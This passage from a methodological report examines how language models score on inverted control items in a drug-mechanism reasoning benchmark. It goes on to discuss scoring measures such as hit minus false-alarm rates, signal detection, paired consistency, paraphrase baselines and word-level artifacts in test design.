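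The same uncertainty affects the inverted controls in the opposite direction. If a model finds a genuine route from the drug to the disease that avoids the reversed link, its answer is reasonable but scored as wrong. Mohan and Karaletsos compared mechanisms with the reference only for positive samples, so the published figures don't show how often this happened. o3's score of 62.7% may therefore be somewhat too low.

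### Did the examples in the prompt favour acceptance?

The Add-Link prompts included eight worked examples, five positive and three negative. Mohan and Karaletsos added them because GPT-4o otherwise had trouble returning a well-structured mechanism. An uneven mix of examples can push a model towards the more common answer, which is called *majority-label bias*.

There is decent evidence for the effect in general. *BiasICL* (2025) gave models that handle both images and text a fixed number of example diagnoses and varied how many were positive. The models gave a positive diagnosis more often when the prompt contained more positive examples. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), models judged whether a step of reasoning was correct, using prompts that drew on 128 to 1,024 examples, of which 66% to 95% showed correct steps. In one comparison, ordinary prompting with examples caught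 only 42 of 104 incorrect steps, while a method designed to avoid the bias caught 93. The drug prompts, however, had only eight examples, of which 62.5% were positive.

The mix of examples probably explains some of the acceptance of reversed chains, but it can't explain why GPT-4o did so much worse on deep items than on surface ones. The prompt had five positive examples and three negative ones for both kinds of item, yet in the closed setting GPT-4o got 92.3% of the surface inverted controls right and only 21.7% of the deep ones. The earlier check on ordinary mechanisms used an even more lopsided prompt, with four positive examples and one negative, and GPT-4o still rejected 98% of the negatives, though those were easier because they contained no ready-made chain to accept. An easy way to test the effect of the mix would be to run the items again with three positive examples and five negative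 ones.

### Do models do better on negatives?

Mohan and Karaletsos's first conclusion is that most models do better on negative samples than on positive ones, "possibly because they offer stronger syntactic cues". They name o3-mini as the exception. The next table separates the two kinds of negative in the open setting. Each figure is a percentage averaged over surface and deep items, and the last two columns also average over Delete-Link and Invert-Link.

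| Model | Add-Link positives | Inverted negatives | Delete/Invert positives | Random-target negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 68 | 34 | 82 |
| o3 | 99 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 72 | 52 | 54 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 77 | 55 | 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91 | 77 | 63 | 83 |

The conclusion holds for random-target negatives but not for inverted ones. Four of the five models did worse on inverted negatives than on the matching positives, by 14 to 33 points. GPT-4o was the exception, but only because it rejected so many surface items, both positives and inverted negatives. On deep items, all five models did worse on the inverted negatives in both the open and closed settings.

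The results also depend on the averaging method. The published averages closely match those obtained by weighting each combination of family and depth equally, which gives Add-Link a third of the weight although it supplies two thirds of the items. If every item counts equally, o3 scores 84% on positives and 70% on negatives in the open setting, instead of 69% and 74%. o4-mini and Qwen3-4B also switch to doing better on positives, though only by two or three points, and only GPT-4o still does better on negatives. Neither weighting is the correct one, because an average over such different items mostly reflects how many of each kind the designers included.

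The conclusion also does not extend to the closed setting. There, the published averages are higher for the positives with GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen3-4B, equal with o4-mini, and higher for the negatives only with o3-mini.

Mohan and Karaletsos called the Add-Link result unexpected, since the positive and negative samples require the same information. But ignoring directions doesn't hurt a model's accuracy on the positives, while it makes the model fail the negatives, so some structure matching would produce this result.

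Random-target negatives have the same weakness as WIQA's questions about wildfires and waves. As Mohan and Karaletsos acknowledge, the literature is unlikely to connect a randomly chosen protein with the drug or the disease.

When models got the negative controls wrong, their explanations often showed that they had mistaken the unrelated protein for part of the mechanism, an error specific to these items. The mistake seems understandable, at least for Delete-Link, because being told that a drug has stopped acting on a protein suggests that it used to, and that this mattered. o3-mini was especially prone to this error, with about 40% correct on the Delete-Link negatives in the open setting. When the prompt included the mechanism, o3-mini could check whether the protein was part of it, and it scored 98% on the surface negatives and 93% on the deep ones.

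### Deleted and reversed links deep in the mechanism

The lowest scores in the study are for positive Delete-Link and Invert-Link items with deep links in the open setting. Mohan and Karaletsos also calculated a relaxed score for the open setting, which accepts "Partially Blocked" as well. The last row of the table shows the expected score from picking one of the four answers at random.

| Model | Delete, open | Delete, open, relaxed | Delete, closed | Invert, open | Invert, open, relaxed | Invert, closed |
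|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6 | 84.9 | 93.0 | 10.1 | 54.9 | 72.2 |
| o3 | 14.6 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 32.6 | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| o3-mini | 28.3 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 16.7 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 82.9 | 93.0 | 30.6 | 78.1 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.6 | 64.0 | 84.4 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 83.6 |
| *Random choice* | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 50 |

On the strict score, no model did much better than chance in the open setting, and the OpenAI models did much worse than chance on the reversed links. They were not guessing, since 55% of the responses to these items were "Partially Blocked", a figure that fits the four OpenAI models. Qwen3-4B behaved differently. The gap between its strict and relaxed scores implies that it chose "Partially Blocked" for 38% of the deleted links and only 2% of the reversed ones.

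Whether "Partially Blocked" is a mistake depends on the drug. It was a fair answer in the case mentioned earlier, where a web search confirmed pathways missing from DrugMechDB, but Mohan and Karaletsos judged it unjustified in others. They conclude that the true scores lie between the strict and relaxed ones. For o3 on deleted links, that means between 15% and 85%, which is too wide a range to show much about how well o3 reasons.

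On reversed links, the relaxed score accepts three of the four answers, all except "No Effect", so random choice would earn 75%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3-4B all score below that. GPT-4o must have answered "No Effect", meaning that the drug would work as usual, on about 45% of these items, unless some of its answers were unusable.

GPT-4o answered "No Effect" even more often on surface items, in which the drug itself has the opposite effect on its target. In the open setting, its strict score on these items was 15.1% and its relaxed score 47.2%, so it answered "No Effect" in up to 53% of them. It scored 93.8% when the prompt included the mechanism. Without the mechanism, it may have recalled that the drug treats the disease and relied on that alone. Incomplete records of how the drug works don't justify answering "No Effect", because one of the drug's routes has been reversed, whatever others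 it may have.

Mohan and Karaletsos describe one example of an unjustified "Partially Blocked" in detail. In the item, the antibiotic ceftriaxone increases the activity of penicillin-binding protein 2 (PBP2) instead of decreasing it. The altered link starts at the drug, so this is a surface item by their definition, although they bring it up while discussing deep ones. Fenton, Tomberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mutations in PBP2 from ceftriaxone-resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* that, in the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, PBP2 links the strands of the cell wall together, and ceftriaxone kills the bacterium by disabling PBP2. A version of the drug that made PBP2 more active would not work as an antibiotic, at least by this route.

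o4-mini reasoned instead that more PBP2 might "require higher Ceftriaxone concentrations to achieve the same degree of PBP inhibition". Mohan and Karaletsos call this contrary to logic, since the drug no longer inhibits PBP2 at any concentration. The reasoning does resemble something real. Bacteria can survive related antibiotics by making more of the target protein, as the researchers behind *Mutations in the Two-Component GluS-GluR Regulatory System Confer Resistance to β-Lactam Antibiotics* found in a species that infects rice. A higher dose might help against such bacteria, because the drug still works on each copy of the protein. It looks as if o4-mini replaced the strange situation in the question with this familiar one. It noticed the word "increases" but did not apply it to what the drug does.

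Even here, the answer key is less secure than it seems. Su Lab's *Path ID*, the DrugMechDB page for one ceftriaxone record on gonorrhoea, lists PBP2 as the drug's only protein target. But *Target Fidelity and Failure*, a study of another bacterium, reports that ceftriaxone binds strongly to two different penicillin-binding proteins. If that is also true of the bacterium in the question, a drug that activated PBP2 might still help through another target, and "Partially Blocked" would be defensible, though o4-mini's argument for it would still be bad. A smaller gap is that the record says PBP2 "participates in" building the cell wall. That relation has no sign, so anyone who multiplies signs along the path has to assume it is positive.

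Mohan and Karaletsos say that once the score is relaxed, models do as well on deep reversed links as on surface ones. This is roughly true of GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, but o3-mini scores 61% on deep links and 71% on surface ones, and Qwen3-4B scores 58% and 80%. For deleted links, every model still does worse on the deep items.

Why deep links are harder remains unclear. Longer chains may leave more room for error, and Mohan and Karaletsos tested this on 2,000 OpenAI results for the deep positives, 22% of which were correct. Accuracy seemed to fall as the mechanism got longer, but in a statistical model they fitted, neither the mechanism's length nor the altered link's distance from the drug or from the disease had a significant effect. They suspect that errors in the answer key may have hidden a real effect. The closed setting, where the models were given the mechanism, offers cleaner evidence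 that depth matters, because all five models scored lower on deep positives than on surface ones in both families.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published results on these items for later models, so the scores cover only models released in 2024 and 2025. They are weak evidence of how the models available at the end of 2026 would perform, since those are much stronger reasoners.

The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, for which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 467 questions about when a drug is unsafe and tested 28 models on them. Some questions come in pairs that differ in one fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, which determines whether a safety rule applies. These are not inverted controls, because no link in a mechanism changes direction. But a model has to give up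 a familiar judgement when the reason for it disappears, much as it does when a link reverses.

In one question, the rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older patients whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min, and the patient's is 52. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, first concluded correctly that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. It then chose tramadol, based on a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys.

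Most of the models did worse when the changed fact removed a warning than when it introduced one. On average, they were right in 37.1% and 57.7% of these cases, respectively. GPT-5.2 scored 42.6% and 63.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35.3% and 62.0%. Models that wrongly kept a warning had usually noticed the new fact. Hou and colleagues found that 85.6% of the wrong answers to these questions mentioned it.

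Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 28 models, did slightly better at withdrawing warnings (77.9%) than at applying them (74.6%). It got both questions right in only 48.3% of the pairs. Hou and colleagues suggest, based on the pairs it solved, that it explicitly tied each judgement to the conditions of the rule.

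## How should answers to inverted samples be scored?

A score on inverted controls means little without the score on positive samples, because a model that rejects every claim gets every inverted control right. The table shows how four simple strategies would score on a yes-or-no version of Add-Link, in which the model accepts or rejects the claim that a drug treats a disease. The random-target column covers negatives in which no chain reaches the disease. It is hypothetical, since Add-Link has no such negatives.

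| Strategy | Positives | Inverted negatives | Random-target negatives | Average of positives and inverted | Average of positives and random-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always reject | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Accept any complete chain | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Multiply the signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For each type of item, some strategy that ignores directions scores perfectly. Only the average of the scores on positives and inverted negatives distinguishes the strategy that uses directions. Pooling all the negatives again lets a strategy that ignores directions score highly. For example, if the items were 50% positives, 40% random-target negatives and 10% inverted negatives, accepting any complete chain would score 90%.

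### Hit rates and false alarms

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of positive samples that a model accepts. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of negative samples that it accepts, so its accuracy on the negatives is 1 − F. When the negatives are inverted controls, H − F measures how much more often the model accepts a valid chain than a reversed one. A model that ignores directions accepts both at the same rate and scores 0, whether that rate is 5% or 95%. A model that uses the directions perfectly scores 1, and one that gets every item backwards scores −1.

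Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of items. If a share p of the items are positive, accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), so a model that accepts everything scores p. H − F doesn't change with the mix.

The next table gives these rates for the deep Add-Link items, calculated for this report from the accuracies that Mohan and Karaletsos published.

| Model | Open H | Open F | Open H − F | Closed H | Closed F | Closed H − F |
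|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.478 | 0.559 | −0.081 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.039 |
| o3 | 0.984 | 0.373 | 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.912 |
| o3-mini | 0.911 | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.985 | 0.171 | 0.814 |
| o4-mini | 0.961 | 0.296 | 0.665 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.860 | 0.352 | 0.508 | 0.982 | 0.080 | 0.902 |

In both settings, o3 ranks first on hits alone but second to o4-mini on H − F, because o4-mini raised fewer false alarms.

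Supplying the mechanisms mostly made GPT-4o more likely to accept chains, whether valid or reversed. Its hit rate rose by 34 points and its false-alarm rate by 22. o3, o3-mini and o4-mini already accepted over 90% of the valid chains without help, so they improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms (28 points fewer for o3). Qwen3-4B's hit rate rose by 12 points and its false-alarm rate fell by 27, so poor recall of the mechanisms had apparently been making it reject valid chains as well as accept reversed ones.

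GPT-4o's score in the open setting is negative because it accepted reversed chains more often than valid ones. The gap is nearly four standard errors if we treat the items as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o may have judged the new link by itself, without accounting for the drug's effect on the link's starting point. Suppose a drug lowers a protein and the new link makes that protein raise something harmful. The drug should help, but the link sounds bad. In the inverted version, the protein lowers the harmful thing, so the link sounds good, but the drug would make things worse. A model that judges only the link gets both items wrong. If the drugs in the dataset lower the link's starting point more often than they raise it, this habit would push H − F below zero. Splitting the items by the drug's effect on that starting point would test this explanation.

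### Telling the two kinds of error apart

H − F doesn't show whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on the two kinds of item) of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often unnecessarily.

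Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, describes such behaviour with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the observer separates the two kinds of item, and the *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence it demands before saying "yes":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of c is positive when the observer is biased toward "no" and negative when it is biased toward "yes".

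By these formulas, GPT-4o's sensitivity on the deep Add-Link items was close to zero both without the mechanisms (−0.20) and with them (0.14). Its criterion moved from almost neutral (−0.05) without the mechanisms to −0.85 with them. o3 in the open setting leaned towards acceptance about as strongly as GPT-4o did with the mechanisms, with a criterion of −0.91, but its sensitivity was much higher, at 2.47.

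The formulas fail for o3 in the closed setting because its hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. Researchers usually adjust the rate to slightly below 1, but *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when every hit rate is near its ceiling, differences in d′ reflect false alarms alone. If o3 had only become stricter, with the same sensitivity as in the open setting, lowering its false alarms to 0.088 would also have lowered its hit rate to about 0.87. It accepted every valid chain, so it must have become better at telling valid chains from invalid ones, although we can't say exactly how much better.

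The distinction between criterion and sensitivity matters when trying to improve a model. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of several models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activations. When they then trained models to imitate their own shifted versions, the new criterion persisted without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion. Giving GPT-4o fewer positive examples in the Add-Link prompt would presumably shift its criterion. If so, hits and false alarms would fall together, and the score on inverted controls would rise while H − F stayed near zero.

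A criterion can also include a preference for one word. To measure this, Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant approval. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "No" accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. A test about drug effects could do the same by asking whether the treatment would fail.

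### Scoring items in pairs

Rates for whole groups don't show whether a model judges both a valid chain and its reversal correctly. Gardner and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, *contrast consistency*, which gives credit only if the model answers every member of a matched set correctly. Suppose each set contains one positive sample and its inverted twin. A model that accepts everything, rejects everything, or accepts any sample that contains a chain then scores 0, while random guessing scores 25% on average.

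Two separate accuracies only put limits on consistency. If a model gets a share a of the positives right and a share b of their twins, the share of pairs with both right lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because a pair can't be fully right unless its harder half is. The lower limit is reached when no pair contains two errors. The errors then affect as many pairs as possible, (1 − a) + (1 − b), and the rest are fully right. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every value in between can occur. Since b is 1 − F, a + b − 1 equals H − F. When H − F is positive, it is therefore the smallest share of pairs that the model can have got fully right.

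These limits can be narrow or so wide that they are almost useless. If the deep Add-Link items were twins, o3's consistency in the open setting would be between 61.1% and 62.7%, while GPT-4o's could be anywhere from 0% to 44.1%. At 44.1%, GPT-4o would follow the directions in nearly half of the mechanisms. At 0%, out of 1,000 pairs, it would accept both versions in 478, reject both in 441 and get both wrong in the other 81.

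But the positive and negative items may not be matched pairs, since Mohan and Karaletsos do not say that each negative corresponds to a particular positive. They report accuracy only by group, which isn't enough to calculate consistency even if the items are paired. If they aren't, part of any difference between H and F could come from the choice of drugs and diseases, though that part should be small with 1,000 random choices on each side. A new test could avoid this problem by giving each pair a shared label and publishing the answer to every item.

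In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) recorded answers in pairs. The task was to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. In each of 33 cases, the original summary supported code A, and an edited version supported a different code, B. Qwen3-14B chose A without B for 68.9% of the original samples and B without A for 44.7% of the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it did both, was 33.3%, but those two numbers alone would have allowed anything from 13.6% to 44.7%.

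### A score with room for "neither"

Some answers are neither the old conclusion nor its opposite. Saha Roy scored an answer v = +1 for A without B, −1 for B without A, and 0 for anything else, and defined *directional sensitivity* as

D = (average v on the originals − average v on the edited versions) / 2.

When the only possible answers are +1 and −1, the averages are 2H − 1 and 2F − 1, so D equals H − F. The zero matters when a model stops giving its old answer but doesn't give the new one.

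Qwen3-14B scored D = 0.51, with 0.29 from dropping A and 0.22 from adopting B. A smaller model that Saha Roy had trained on Qwen3-14B's output scored 0.24, with 0.20 from dropping A, and gave the right code for only 8.3% of the edited summaries. A model can therefore get a respectable D while rarely switching correctly, so D does not measure the share of cases in which a model switched correctly.

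The drug test would benefit from this kind of scoring. In Invert-Link, an answer could earn +1 for "No Effect", −1 for "Contra-indicated" and 0 for the two kinds of blocking, at least for mechanisms where reversing the link makes the disease worse.

### Comparing a reversal with a harmless edit

Reversing a link also changes the wording of the prompt, and models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap, and 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The 14.9% is therefore not enough to show that the model is sensitive to gender.

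They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. Larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed about 6% of its answers when paraphrasing altered 5% of the text, and about 14% when paraphrasing altered 60%.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a medical dataset whose creators had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions. They ran 120 tests across four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures of change. Only 5 tests showed a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, and all 5 involved expressive language ("really", "very", exclamations) and the smaller model. Repeating the same prompt to measure random variation was not an adequate substitute for the paraphrase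 control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repetition did, but 12 of those were not distinguishable from paraphrasing.

The test could have missed a real effect of gender, because the dataset had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes effects harder to detect. The method can still find large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

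General instability can make a model look better than it is on inverted controls, whereas in research on bias it can make a model look worse. Suppose a model accepts 82% of the original items, and any edit flips 14% of its acceptances and 14% of its rejections. It would accept about 73% of the items after a reversal. H − F would then be 0.09, more than twice GPT-4o's score in the closed setting, even though the model's answers don't depend on the direction of the effect. This problem probably affects the drug test less, because its positive samples also contain an unfamiliar link. It fully affects a test that compares published mechanisms with reversed copies, so such a test should compare the reversed copies with reworded ones instead.

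Harmless edits sometimes have little effect on models' answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrases flipped fewer than 9% of three models' decisions, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% that flipped on simple repetition. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that neutral new evidence about a patient changed models' judgments little on average, while evidence of improvement or decline changed them much more. In *Framing Matters* (2026), two ways of reframing a decision had clear effects beyond those of paraphrasing, but more vivid narration had almost none. The size of the effect varies so much between tests that it seems unsafe to assume one test's estimate applies to another.

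Counting changed answers is also less informative than tracking their direction. In Saha Roy's test, Qwen3-14B gave the same answer as before only two thirds of the time after an irrelevant edit of matched length. But its rate of choosing A fell only from 68.9% to 64.4%, because most of the changes cancelled out. When the edit reversed the evidence, the rate fell to about 10%.

### Small changes in probability

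In simulations with known effects, Yang and colleagues found that per-sample measures often detected moderate effects that aggregate measures almost never did. A per-sample measure compares the probabilities that the model gave to each answer before and after the edit. The flip rate, an aggregate measure, records only whether the final answer changed. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, only the per-sample measure records the change.

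Neither kind gives the direction of a change, so they used regression to estimate it. They tested this on biographies of professors and nurses. Making the subject of a biography female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about half a unit, but it flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

An inverted control should lower the probability of "yes", so the natural measure is the size of the drop from the valid chain to the inverted one. This measure also helps when models answer "yes" to both chains. A model that gives both the same probability is ignoring the reversal, while one that gives the valid chain a higher probability distinguishes them but accepts too readily. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so a rough substitute is the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs. The drug test used five runs for the OpenAI models,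 which allows only six possible values.

### When the harmless edit is too large

A comparison can also go wrong because the harmless edit changes far more words than the reversal. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this problem while auditing software that checks whether two texts mean the same thing. The software converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and approves the pair if the lists are similar enough.

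Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can change nearly all of them. Frias measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Overlap with the original instruction averaged about 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for restatements. One check in actual use approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also approved all 56 edits that broke the meaning, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". In the terms used above, H and F were both 1, so H − F was 0.

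The difference in overlap also misled Frias. Across 20 instructions and nine embedding set-ups, the reversal changed the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 cases. For a while this was a headline result, and it appeared to show that embeddings are nearly insensitive to reversal. Language-model agents then reviewed the work under scoring rules fixed beforehand and found that the comparison was flawed because it set small edits against large ones. When Frias held overlap constant, reversals changed the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

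The audit was small, with ten pairs in each condition of each task and one person labelling them, so its figures may not carry over to other texts. But a larger sample would not have fixed the mistake, because the imbalance was in the design. Frias's solution was to vary meaning and wording separately, which works equally well for drug mechanisms:

| | Wording close to the original | Wording far from the original |
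|---|---|---|
| **Same overall effect** | "Increases" becomes "raises" | The whole chain in new words |
| **Opposite overall effect** | "Increases" becomes "decreases" | The reversed chain in new words |

Calculating H − F separately for each column compares valid and reversed chains with about the same amount of rewording. The double inversion described earlier belongs in the upper left cell because it restores the original effect.

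## Can a model pass without following the mechanism?

A model can get inverted controls right without following the mechanism if some other feature of the items predicts the answer, and inverting the effect can itself create such a feature.

Suppose a test has 1,000 positive samples, and the new link is "increases" in 700 and "decreases" in 300. Reversing every new link gives 1,000 negatives.

| New link says | Positives | Inverted negatives | Share that are positive |
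|---|---|---|---|
| "increases" | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| "decreases" | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A model can now get 70% of the items right from this one word alone, by accepting those that say "increases" and rejecting the rest.

H − F doesn't reveal that the model ignores the rest of the chain. The model's hit rate is 0.7 and its false-alarm rate is 0.3, so it scores 0.4. Scoring in pairs doesn't reveal this either. The model gets both versions right whenever the positive version says "increases", so its consistency is 70%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

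The remedy is to balance the directions within the positives before inverting anything. If 500 positives use "increases" and 500 use "decreases", the negatives will have the same split, and the word alone won't predict whether an item is positive or negative. The author could drop 400 of the "increases" items or look for more mechanisms that need "decreases", which by the sign rule are those whose other links multiply to a plus. For example, if a drug raises a protein and the new link leads from that protein to something that worsens a disease, the drug helps only if the new link is "decreases".

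Balancing one word may not be enough. If the last link is nearly always "worsens", a model can work out the answer from the earlier links without using the last one. Using every pattern of signs equally often prevents this. Surface items need particular care because the new link connects directly to the drug. If that link usually leads to something that worsens the disease, "decreases" will usually be right. This could explain some of GPT-4o's success on surface inverted controls. Mohan and Karaletsos have released their dataset, so anyone can check for this imbalance by counting the words.

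### When does a single word give the answer away?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) generalise the requirement in *Competency Problems*. In a *competency problem*, no single input feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Their example is the word "amazing", which appears mostly in favourable film reviews. A program that sorts real reviews should use it, but a test of understanding shouldn't reward the program for relying on the word, because "amazing" can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "not".

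They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. This claim is strong, and they concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. It seems right for direction words in a causal chain, since we can't infer the outcome from "increases" without knowing what increases and what effect that has.

To show how artifacts arise, they imagine an author who draws items from an unbiased source but sometimes throws one back. If an item has the feature and its label is 0, the author rejects it with probability r and draws again. In the unbiased source, half the items with the feature have label 1 and half have label 0. The author keeps all of the first half and a share 1 − r of the second, so

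p(y = 1 | feature) = ½ / [½ + ½(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r).

If an author rejects no unwanted items, the probability is 0.5. Rejecting a third of them raises it to 0.6, and rejecting all of them raises it to 1. The 70% in the example above corresponds to an r of about 0.57. The formula can describe the result even if nobody literally works this way.

Collecting more items in the same way doesn't help. The expected share stays at 1/(2 − r) while the random variation around it shrinks, so the artifact becomes easier to detect. For a feature that appears n times, with label 1 in a share p̂ of the cases, the test statistic is

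z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

If p̂ is 0.6 and n is 1,000, z is about 6.3, which would almost never happen by chance. With only 100 items, the same p̂ gives a z of 2. Testing many words requires a stricter threshold, because some will look biased by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and corrected for that number. With two labels, the corrected threshold would be a z of about 5.

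Models learn even mild biases of this kind. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI only single words as input. It assigned the label associated with each word a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly biased words than for weakly biased ones. A drug test has only 66 kinds of link, so its author could check all the labels in a few minutes.

### Can editing remove the bias?

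*Competency Problems* also gives conditions under which small edits to existing items remove an artifact. Among edited items that contain a feature, let e be the share in which the edit added it and s the share in which the edit changed the label. Under strong independence assumptions, the feature stops predicting the label only if the original data had no bias (r = 0), the edit always added the feature (e = 1), or the edit changed the label half the time (s = ½). Gardner and colleagues consider only the third condition practical for ordinary language.

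They checked it against hand-edited items from the contrast sets described earlier. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median s across words was 0.43, and the edited items had lost nearly all their single-word artifacts. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the artifacts looked much the same as before.

Inverted controls also change the label every time. The proof's e = 1 case doesn't apply to them, even though every "increases" in an inverted link replaces a "decreases", because the proof assumes that items without the feature are evenly split between the labels. That may hold for "amazing", but an item without "increases" contains "decreases", which is just as biased the other way. If 30% of the "decreases" items are positive and we flip both the word and the label, 70% of the resulting "increases" items are positive, so the edit leaves the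 bias unchanged.

Mixing in double inversions, which don't change the answer, brings s to one half. Suppose we give half of the 1,000 positives a single inversion and half a double one, and use only the edited versions. "Increases" now appears in the first link of 150 positives and 150 negatives, and "decreases" in 350 of each. But the bias can move to the second link. If that link was "decreases" in 80% of the originals, it still is in 80% of the negatives, where it wasn't edited, but in only 20% of the positives, where it was inverted. It is better to start by balancing every link among the original positives, which avoids both problems.

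### Negatives that look wrong

Even when the words are balanced, a model can pass without following the mechanism if the negatives are less believable than the positives. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, found this problem in tests of models that match images with captions. A model saw an image and had to choose between the right caption and a near-copy. Programs had produced the near-copies by swapping or replacing words, which gave captions such as "The grass is eating the horse." The researchers had two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, each pick the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 models that saw the image.

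Their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions written by ChatGPT, which they told to avoid errors of grammar and common sense. People then removed any caption that happened to fit the image. The last step deals with whatever bias remains:

1. For each item, each text-only model scores both captions, and the score of the wrong one is subtracted from the score of the right one.
2. The two differences give the item a position on a square grid, with zero at the centre.
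3. For each pair of cells on opposite sides of the centre, the algorithm discards random items from the fuller cell until the two are equal.

Afterwards, for every item whose correct caption looks more plausible and more grammatical, another item has a correct caption that looks worse by about the same amount. The two text-only models scored between 49% and 50% on the resulting set of items.

Hsieh and colleagues left out items in which the wrong caption contains an added "no" or "not". Filtering could not fix these items, because the added word itself marks the wrong answer. In their training experiments, an image-reading model easily learned this cue. After training on captions with added negations, it scored 99.5% on the old negation items, compared with 61.2% for a model trained without them. The same training changed scores on SugarCrepe's own items by less than a percentage point.

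An inverted control avoids this problem if both direction words are common among the positives. Replacing "increases" with "does not increase" would bring the problem back, and would also describe a blocked link instead of a reversed one.

SugarCrepe is less secure than it looked, because its refinement removes only the biases that its two text-only models can detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested other models on the text alone. The grammar model used for filtering averaged 52.7%, but two close relatives, trained for different purposes, reached about 68%. A captioning model run without the image averaged 82.4%, almost ten points above CLIP, a standard model that does see the image. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) improves on this by balancing its items against three text-only models, though a fourth might still detect a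 bias.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source. Add-Link comes fairly close to this, since the new link is invented in both the positives and the negatives. A test that compares published mechanisms with reversed copies does not, because its positives are true statements that a model may have read many times and its negatives are false. A model could therefore pass by recognizing which links are true. A test designer could have a model rate the plausibility of each link on its own, then balance the ratings between positives and negatives, as SugarCrepe does.

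### Answering from part of the item

A *partial-input baseline* can uncover artifacts nobody thought to look for. The researcher hides part of the input that the answer should depend on and checks whether a model can still beat chance.

A model can score above chance on a test with very little information. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions and pairs each question with one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negative words, without showing it the questions. The classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Removing the count of negative words lowered its accuracy to 62.5%, a much larger drop than removing any other feature caused.

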